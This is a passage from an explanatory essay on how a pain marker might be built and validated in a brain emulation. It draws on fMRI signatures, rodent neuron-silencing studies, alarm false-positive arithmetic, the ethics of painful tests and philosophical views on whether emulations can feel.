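The total did best everywhere except the ventral posterolateral thalamus, where the other two measures did slightly better. Each figure comes from only six energies, so the small differences mean little. Still, the total accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in every region, and it is close to what some forward models use to drive blood flow. *Neuropathic Pain Causes Pyramidal Neuronal Hyperactivity in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that stronger painful stimuli produced more activity in the cingulate neurons of awake mice.

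The local field potential provides a second result in favour of coarse signals. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Local field potential decoding of the onset and intensity of acute pain*, used it to distinguish painful from harmless laser heat in rats with about 80 percent accuracy. Its peak accuracy was slightly higher than that of spikes from the same recordings. Adding the spikes made accuracy rise sooner after the laser came on but did not raise the peak.

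This comparison put spikes at a disadvantage, because an electrode picks up individual spikes from only a handful of neurons, while a field potential reflects the activity of far more. An emulation would provide every neuron's spikes. The field potential features that worked well were rhythms of 4 to 8 and 60 to 100 cycles per second, which blood flow is too slow to show. The result suggests that operators may not need to know what each neuron did, but it doesn't show that a signal as slow as BOLD would work equally well.

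In all of these experiments, researchers measured how well a signal predicted the laser setting. A modeller testing a virtual painkiller wants to know whether the burn hurts less, which can't be determined from the laser setting. In the rats with an inflamed paw, avoidance behaviour did not track temperature. None of these studies tested whether a total spike count would follow the temperature or the avoidance behaviour.

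Operators could also choose a level of detail between neurons and voxels by averaging the activity of each cell type in each region. Cell types have counterparts in other brains, so a marker built this way could transfer between emulations. Corder and colleagues found that the amygdala neurons active during painful stimulation expressed Rspo2, a gene that marks cells for unpleasant experiences, but not a gene that marks cells for pleasant ones. Connections can also help identify pain neurons. Ko and colleagues found that pain neurons in the mouse cingulate receive input from thalamic neurons that respond to pain, and itch neurons from those that respond to itch. An operator could trace those connections in an emulation with accurate wiring, but not in the Digital Brain, where individual connections are random.

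### Testing what the activity does

A group of neurons may fire during a burn because it makes the burn unpleasant, or because it raises the heart rate, directs attention to the arm, or prepares a movement. A decoder can use activity with any of these roles. One way to tell the roles apart is to silence the neurons and see what changes.

Corder and colleagues bred mice in which amygdala neurons active during a pin prick produced an artificial receptor that let a drug switch them off later. With these neurons off, the mice pulled their paws away from painful stimuli as readily as before, but they tended the paw less and tried to escape less often. On a track with painfully hot and cold ends, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed longer. They still behaved normally on an anxiety test and preferred sugar water, so the drug had not simply made them passive. The finding fits rare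 human cases in which damage to the same part of the amygdala leaves people able to detect a painful stimulus without finding it unpleasant.

*Neural ensembles that encode nocifensive mechanical and heat pain* (Zhang, Kupari and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in the mouse spinal cord. Silencing the neurons that had responded to painful pressure largely stopped mice from licking, lifting and shaking a paw after a sharp prick, but did not change their response to heat. Silencing the neurons that had responded to painful heat reduced the response to heat but not to the prick. Withdrawal reflexes were normal in both cases.

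Behaviour that looks like suffering depends on these spinal neurons, but that does not show that their activity is enough to indicate pain. The researchers identified the neurons while the mice were under anaesthesia. If the mice felt nothing at that time, the neurons can be active without pain, as one would expect early in the pathway.

Researchers can test that by switching neurons on, which doesn't always have the opposite effect of silencing them. Ko and colleagues found that silencing the cingulate's pain neurons reduced responses to pain, and silencing its itch neurons reduced responses to itch. Activating either group increased freezing-like behaviour in the mice without strengthening the matching response. However, the New York University group that decoded heat from rat cingulate neurons could raise or lower the rats' aversion to painful heat by using light to change cingulate activity.

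An emulation would allow much cleaner versions of these experiments. When researchers in the spinal study repeated the stimulus three weeks later, the captured neurons and the newly active ones overlapped by 52 percent for pressure and 69 percent for heat. A drug acts for hours, and no two trials in a mouse are alike. In an emulation, operators could choose the exact cells and silence them for ten milliseconds or an hour.

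Researchers would save the emulation's state just before a burn, run the burn, then reload the saved state and run it again with the chosen cells silenced. If they also reused the same random numbers, any difference between the two runs would be due to the silencing. To check that the effect depends on which cells they chose, they could silence a random group of the same size and with the same amount of firing. Finally, they could activate the original cells without a burn and see whether the emulation tried to escape.

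At the Digital Brain's speed, silencing each of its 23,863 voxels in turn, with a ten-second burn each time, would take six to eleven months, and testing every pair would take thousands of years. The operators would need good guesses about which cells to silence, and the animal experiments are a reasonable source. Each run also repeats the burn, so anyone following Sandberg's policy would want to keep the number of runs low.

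The emulation must also be able to show avoidance, so it would need a body or at least readable motor commands. To test whether it later avoided the place where it was burnt, the operators would need it to learn from the burn. CerebroSim could not learn because its synaptic strengths never change. If silencing a group of neurons abolished avoidance, the operators would know that the group drives avoidance, but they could still doubt that avoidance in an emulation involves any feeling.

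### Full access to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. They could read the state of each of its roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

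"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running video games. The researchers removed transistors one at a time to see which games still started. They also checked whether a transistor's activity varied with screen brightness, summed the activity of whole areas to imitate field potentials, and looked for simple patterns across all the transistors. The results were much like those in neuroscience papers, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

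The removal experiment is the most relevant to pain. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the other games may not have needed that part in the same way. Operators who silence a group of neurons and see the emulation stop avoiding burns could wrongly conclude that these are "pain neurons".

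Differences between brains and chips make the comparison less discouraging. Removing a single transistor can crash a chip, whereas a brain usually tolerates the loss of a neuron. Brains also have many types of cell, some of which could plausibly have evolved particular roles in avoiding injury. The chip comparison also relies on only three games, which is a small set of behaviours. Corder and colleagues went somewhat further by testing pressure, heat and cold, as well as anxiety and sugar. The more situations the operators tested, both painful and painless, the less likely they would be to mistake a general-purpose group of cells for one specific to pain.

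A marker can also work when nobody understands the system behind it, as pupil width can. Someone who noticed that one transistor was active only during Donkey Kong could use it to tell which of three games was running, until a fourth game used the same transistor. An emulation's operators can create unnatural brain states, which raise the same problem. If the operators know only that a group of cells fires during burns, they can't tell whether the group still signals pain in such a state. Knowing what the cells do to the rest of the brain would at least let them check whether the cells are still doing it.

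## How could a pain marker be tested in an emulation?

Before the operators can trust a pain marker, whether it uses synthetic BOLD or the spikes of chosen cells, they have to test it on cases where they already know how much pain there is. Wager and colleagues had their volunteers' pain ratings, but the operators may not have ratings from the emulation.

### The label problem

Labelling trials by stimulus, as with the spike decoders, is a poor substitute for pain ratings. In study 2 of the 2013 paper, Wager and colleagues found that the NPS score correlated with reported pain at 0.73 and with temperature at 0.65. Because these correlations are so close, a test that labels trials by temperature could hardly distinguish a marker of pain from a marker of heat. The two differ mainly on trials where the same temperature hurts more or less than usual, and temperature labels can't identify those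 trials.

An emulation that can speak could rate how painful each burn is. The operators could repeat one burn from many different starting states and check whether the marker's scores rise and fall with the ratings. This could show whether the marker relates to reports in the emulation as it does in people, but a faithful copy would call a burn painful whether or not it felt anything.

In people, single-trial scores and pain ratings correlate at only 0.14 to 0.35. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 in an emulation, the operators would need about 200 trials, each involving a burn.

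Ratings can also mislead if the emulation is damaged. A flawed scan might spare the language areas and ruin the insula, leaving an emulation that calls heat painful out of habit. And the first mammal emulations will probably be of mice, which can't give pain ratings.

### Substitutes for a report

If the emulation has a simulated body, the operators can watch its behaviour. Pulling a paw away is weak evidence of pain, because Li and colleagues report that electrical stimulation triggers withdrawal reflexes even in anaesthetised animals. Licking or guarding the paw is better evidence, but it has other causes too. Its absence is also ambiguous, since a drugged mouse on a hot plate may stop licking because the heat no longer hurts or because it can't move properly.

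Some behaviours could reveal lasting pain, which comparing burns with warmth can miss. Li and colleagues describe how mice in persistent pain do less burrowing, nest building and feeding, and how painkillers can restore these behaviours. To show these changes, an emulated mouse would need something to burrow in and simulated hunger. Without hunger, it would ignore food whether or not it was in pain.

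The behaviour of a simulated body also depends on how the builders connected it to the brain. In *Can brains suffer?*, the blogger jacktlab imagines a robot body that approaches when the brain tells it to flee and laughs when the brain tells it to scream. Few builders would do this on purpose, but Eon's team had to choose by hand how strongly its fly's neurons affected the body. A mistake in that choice could make a distressed emulation look calm.

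Weighing heat against a reward requires more of the brain than a reflex does. Suppose, as an invented example, that an emulated mouse has to cross a hot strip to reach sugar water. It crosses at 44°C for a 2 percent solution and at 48°C only for an 8 percent solution, but at 52°C it won't cross for any concentration. If a marker tracks how bad the heat is for the mouse, its scores should rise with the sugar concentration needed to make the mouse cross.

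The operators could also look for a loud noise that the mouse will put up with for the same amount of sugar as the 48°C strip. Mouraux and Iannetti want researchers to compare pain with painless stimuli that are equally salient and unpleasant, and matching the amount of sugar would match the unpleasantness. If the marker scored as high for the noise as for the burn, it would probably be tracking unpleasantness in general.

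Trade-off tests have their own confounds. Persistent pain suppresses motivated behaviour, so a mouse in pain might require more sugar only because it cares less about sugar. Making a trade-off also doesn't prove feeling, since a few lines of code can weigh a temperature against a reward.

Simulated painkillers could also be used to test the marker. Remifentanil lowered the NPS response in people, so a simulated opioid should lower the score in an emulation. This is informative only if the drug acts on simulated receptors and the operators don't otherwise alter the brain's activity. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggests that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones because modellers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. If they removed the activity that the marker measures, the score would fall even if the pain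 remained.

A simulated drug that only paralyses the muscles makes a useful comparison with a simulated opioid. Both would reduce licking, but only the opioid should reduce the marker's score. Li and colleagues describe a two-phase response in mice injected with formalin. Direct activation of nociceptors causes the early phase, while the later phase involves inflammation and increased sensitivity in the nervous system. Opioids often suppress both phases, while drugs that act outside the brain and spinal cord mainly suppress the later one. A good marker should show the same pattern of drug effects, though an emulation without inflamed tissue would need recorded nerve signals as its input.

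Operators can use recordings from the original brain to test whether the emulation responds as that brain did. If a burn produces the same activity in both, they can label the emulation's activity using what they know about the original, such as how the mouse behaved or how the person rated the pain at the time. But matching activity doesn't show that the emulation feels what the original felt.

The operators would have to make these recordings before the scan, because Live Science reports that emulating a human brain will most likely destroy it, and the same is probably true of a mouse brain. The operators should also keep the gap between recording and scan short, because which neurons respond to painful stimuli can change within a week, as it did in Corder and colleagues' mice.

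### A staged test

No single subject could supply all the evidence. A person can rate their pain and have an fMRI scan, but doctors rarely have a reason to put electrodes in a human brain. Researchers can record thousands of neurons in a mouse, but it can't rate its pain, and the NPS doesn't fit its brain. The operators would need to test the NPS on a person's emulation and a separate marker built for mice on a mouse's emulation. They should write down what counts as a failure before each stage.

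Before copying a volunteer's brain, the operators would scan it while the volunteer feels and rates a sequence of painful heat and warmth. They would tune the forward model only on scans of rest and harmless tasks. They would then simulate the same sequence in the emulation, compute synthetic BOLD signals, and compare the pain classifier's scores for these with its scores for the real scans.

The emulation fails the test if warmth scores as high as the burn under many plausible forward models, or if a major region responds in the opposite direction from the same region in the person's brain. If the NPS can't separate burns from warmth in the person's real scans, the operators should drop it for that person before they simulate any burn. They should also scramble the emulation's long-range connections and check that the scrambled version fails. This control would help with the Digital Brain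 too.

**Neural recordings.** Very different networks can produce the same BOLD signal, so the next stage compares the simulated neurons with recordings from real ones. The spikes will never match exactly, since two burns don't produce identical spikes even in one mouse. A fairer standard is how consistent the mouse's own responses are across trials. Suppose the average responses in one half of the real trials correlate with those in the other half at 0.8. An emulation that correlates with the recordings at 0.75 is then about as close as the data can show, while one at 0.3 fails.

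A marker fails this stage if it separates burns from touches in the recorded neurons but not in the simulated ones. If researchers scanned and recorded the same animal, they could locate the fault by running the recorded activity through the forward model and comparing the output with the real scan. If that output matches the scan but the emulation's synthetic BOLD doesn't, the fault is in the emulation. If neither matches, at least part of the fault is in the forward model.

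**Control conditions.** The last stage tests whether the marker responds to pain or to something that usually comes with it.

| Condition | What it has in common with a burn | Result that fails the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless warmth | Heat on the same skin | It scores as high as a burn |
| Startle from a sudden noise | Surprise, arousal and an urge to move | It scores as high as a burn of the same price |
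| Itch | An unpleasant feeling on the skin that demands action | It scores as high as a burn of the same price |
| A burn under simulated anaesthesia | Nociceptive signals and withdrawal reflexes | It scores as high as a burn in the waking emulation |

The operators should also run these conditions on the original person, as far as they can. If a startle raises the score equally in the person and the emulation, the transfer has worked but the marker itself isn't specific to pain. The NPS might well fail this way, since finger tapping is enough to raise it.

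A fall in the marker's score under anaesthesia is weak evidence that it tracks pain, because anaesthetics quieten much of the cortex and would lower almost any score based on cortical activity. A more demanding test would compare the marker's response to a burn and to a touch while the emulation is anaesthetised. If the marker still separates them, it is responding at least in part to nociception.

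### How often would an alarm be right?

If a marker passes, operators might leave it running to warn them of pain. But an emulation that is confused, lonely or frightened may spend a lot of time in distress without being in pain. The 2013 comparison of painful heat with pictures of an ex-partner is a reasonable stand-in. There, the NPS had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 73 percent at the 1.40 cut-off.

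When pain is rare, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of an emulation scored continuously. At the rejection rates, if 1 percent of 1,000 time windows contain pain, the classifier would raise about 8.5 true alarms and 267 false ones. The table adds cases where pain is more common.

| Windows with pain | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Painful windows missed |
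|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 267 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 85 | 243 | 26% | 15 |
| 50% | 425 | 135 | 76% | 75 |

The last row matches the 76 percent that Wager and colleagues report for their evenly split comparison. Their estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 76 to 94 percent for sensitivity and 61 to 84 percent for specificity. Across those ranges, about 2 to 6 percent of alarms would be true at 1 percent prevalence.

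For most alarms to be right at that prevalence, the specificity would have to exceed 99 percent. Showing this takes many painless runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 percent, 300 independent control runs would all stay below the cut-off only about 5 percent of the time. A marker that raised no alarm in 300 varied control runs would therefore very likely have a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, at least for the kinds of control the operators had tried.

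The 2013 rates may not hold after the transfer. Each map averaged eight trials, so scores from single windows would be noisier in a person. An emulation has no scanner noise, which might improve the rates, but errors in the forward model could make them much worse. A second classifier might remove some false alarms. *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) identified distinct fMRI patterns for the two experiences, and the operators could check whether an alarm came with the rejection pattern.

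Whether 267 false alarms are too many depends on how the operators respond to each alarm. If they give a harmless virtual painkiller, treating 276 windows to relieve pain in about 8 may be worthwhile. Shutting down the emulation each time would be much harder to justify.

### Tests that may cause pain

The rating test would take about 200 burns of ten seconds each, or about 33 minutes of burning. If the emulation can feel the burns, the test will cause the pain it is meant to detect. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which Sandberg suggested that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

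Animal researchers work under the "3Rs" of replacement, reduction and refinement, which Li and colleagues recommend for pain studies. The operators could reduce the number of burns by running the painless controls first, since a marker that classifies startle as pain needs no further testing. They could also record every variable during each simulated burn and share the recordings, so that new markers could be tested without burning the emulation again. Finally, they could keep the heat within the range that human volunteers accept.

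Consent is harder to arrange. The original person might agree to the burns before the scan, but the copy will undergo them. Live Science reports that it is an open question whether a human emulation may volunteer for very painful experiments on the understanding that the operators will delete it and restore a backup. Restoring the backup removes the memory of the burn, but any pain the deleted run felt still happened.

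A failed test leaves the operators with a faulty emulation. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing the technology. Sandberg argues that if nobody may switch off a person in the same condition, nobody may switch off the emulation. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he foresees many emulation "patients" that use up resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Operators who expect to reject many early versions should therefore decide what will happen to those versions before running the first.

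### What would a validated marker show?

If a marker passes every stage and an emulation scores high on it during a burn, functionalists would take this as good evidence of pain. They hold that a state is pain because of its causal role, meaning how it relates to inputs, outputs and other internal states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block contrasts this with behaviourism, which sets no conditions on internal states and so attributes minds to some systems that functionalists would say have none. For functionalists, the comparison of neural recordings matters more than a lifelike wince.

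David Chalmers, another philosopher, defends a similar view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the all-chip brain's experience differed greatly from the original's, some small replacement along the way would have to make a large difference to experience, and the surgeons could switch back and forth between the neurons and chips involved. Red might flip to green and back while the person looked at an apple. But the chips do everything the neurons did, so the person would go on saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the all-chip brain has experiences like the original's.

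The argument applies only if the copy preserves the organisation that matters, so it does not support an emulation that fails the comparison with neural recordings. Block is not persuaded by functionalism. He imagines the population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the work of one neuron, and doubts that the system would have any experience.

Functionalists also disagree about a brain with no outputs, which resembles the emulation that cannot speak. jacktlab considers a brain in a vat that receives the signals of a burning hand. If only internal organisation counts, the brain suffers as a whole person would. But if the same impulses could make one body flee and another approach, it is unclear why the brain's state is suffering rather than delight. One answer is that evolution shaped such states to represent danger. An emulation might inherit that history from the brain it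 copies, but a brain that formed by chance would have no such history. jacktlab finds it hard to accept that torturing such a brain would do no harm.

Other philosophers think the material a system is made of matters to whether it is conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports Mandelbaum's objection that specific neural hardware may be essential to consciousness. If so, a validated marker would show that the emulation was in a state corresponding to pain, but not that it felt pain.

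Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers for a different reason. It identifies experience with the web of causes and effects among a system's physical parts, and uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far that web is more than the sum of its parts. The theory doesn't require living tissue, but a computer's circuits stay connected in much the same way whichever program they run, and each one directly affects only a few others. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that a computer would have next to no experience even while simulating a whole human brain. The same network built from physical components, one for each neuron, might have a high Φ. The two machines could produce identical spikes and NPS scores, so on this theory the operators would have to examine the hardware.

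Cision quotes Sandberg as saying that an emulation would have essentially the same "internal causal structure" as the original brain. He means the relations between simulated neurons, whereas in integrated information theory similar words refer to the relations between the parts of the machine.

Sandberg's principle of analogy is meant for people who have to act before anyone settles whether an emulation can feel. As BioEdge quotes it, they should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. A person can follow this rule while doubting that software feels anything. If the original would be in pain in a given state, the operators should treat the emulation as being in pain in that state. A validated marker helps them recognise that state, whether or not the philosophical dispute is resolved.

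The principle allows for exceptions, since it applies "absent countervailing evidence". Sandberg told Ars Technica that internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the simulation was not close at all. An emulation that failed the comparison with neural recordings might have a weaker claim to be treated like the original animal. But he also said software might experience something worse than suffering as we know it, so a failed test would not show that the emulation was comfortable.

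### The claim that emulation makes suffering measurable

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint from the same month as Eon's fly, makes the stronger claim that the fly turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one that can be measured empirically. It also coins the term "mousing" for creating something that can suffer, as a means to an end, while taking no responsibility for what its existence is like.

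The simulated fly can't support the claim about measurement. Eon's account lists no nociceptors among its inputs, and there is no validated marker of fly pain to apply to it. The preprint's other evidence is three experiments on genetically altered mice, presented as establishing that the route to greater intelligence, rather than intelligence itself, determines how much the resulting brain suffers. Even if that interpretation is correct, the experiments concern the effects of particular genes in living mice and provide no way to tell from simulated spikes whether an emulation is in pain.

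Emulation makes it possible to measure neural activity in more detail than any living brain allows, and the staged test relies on this. To convert those measurements into amounts of suffering, researchers need labels from the original animal or person, and they must assume that the same organisation brings the same experience. Functionalists could accept the preprint's claim once a marker had passed such a test. Those who think experience requires living neurons, or hardware with the right physical structure, could accept every measurement and still deny that the emulation had suffered.
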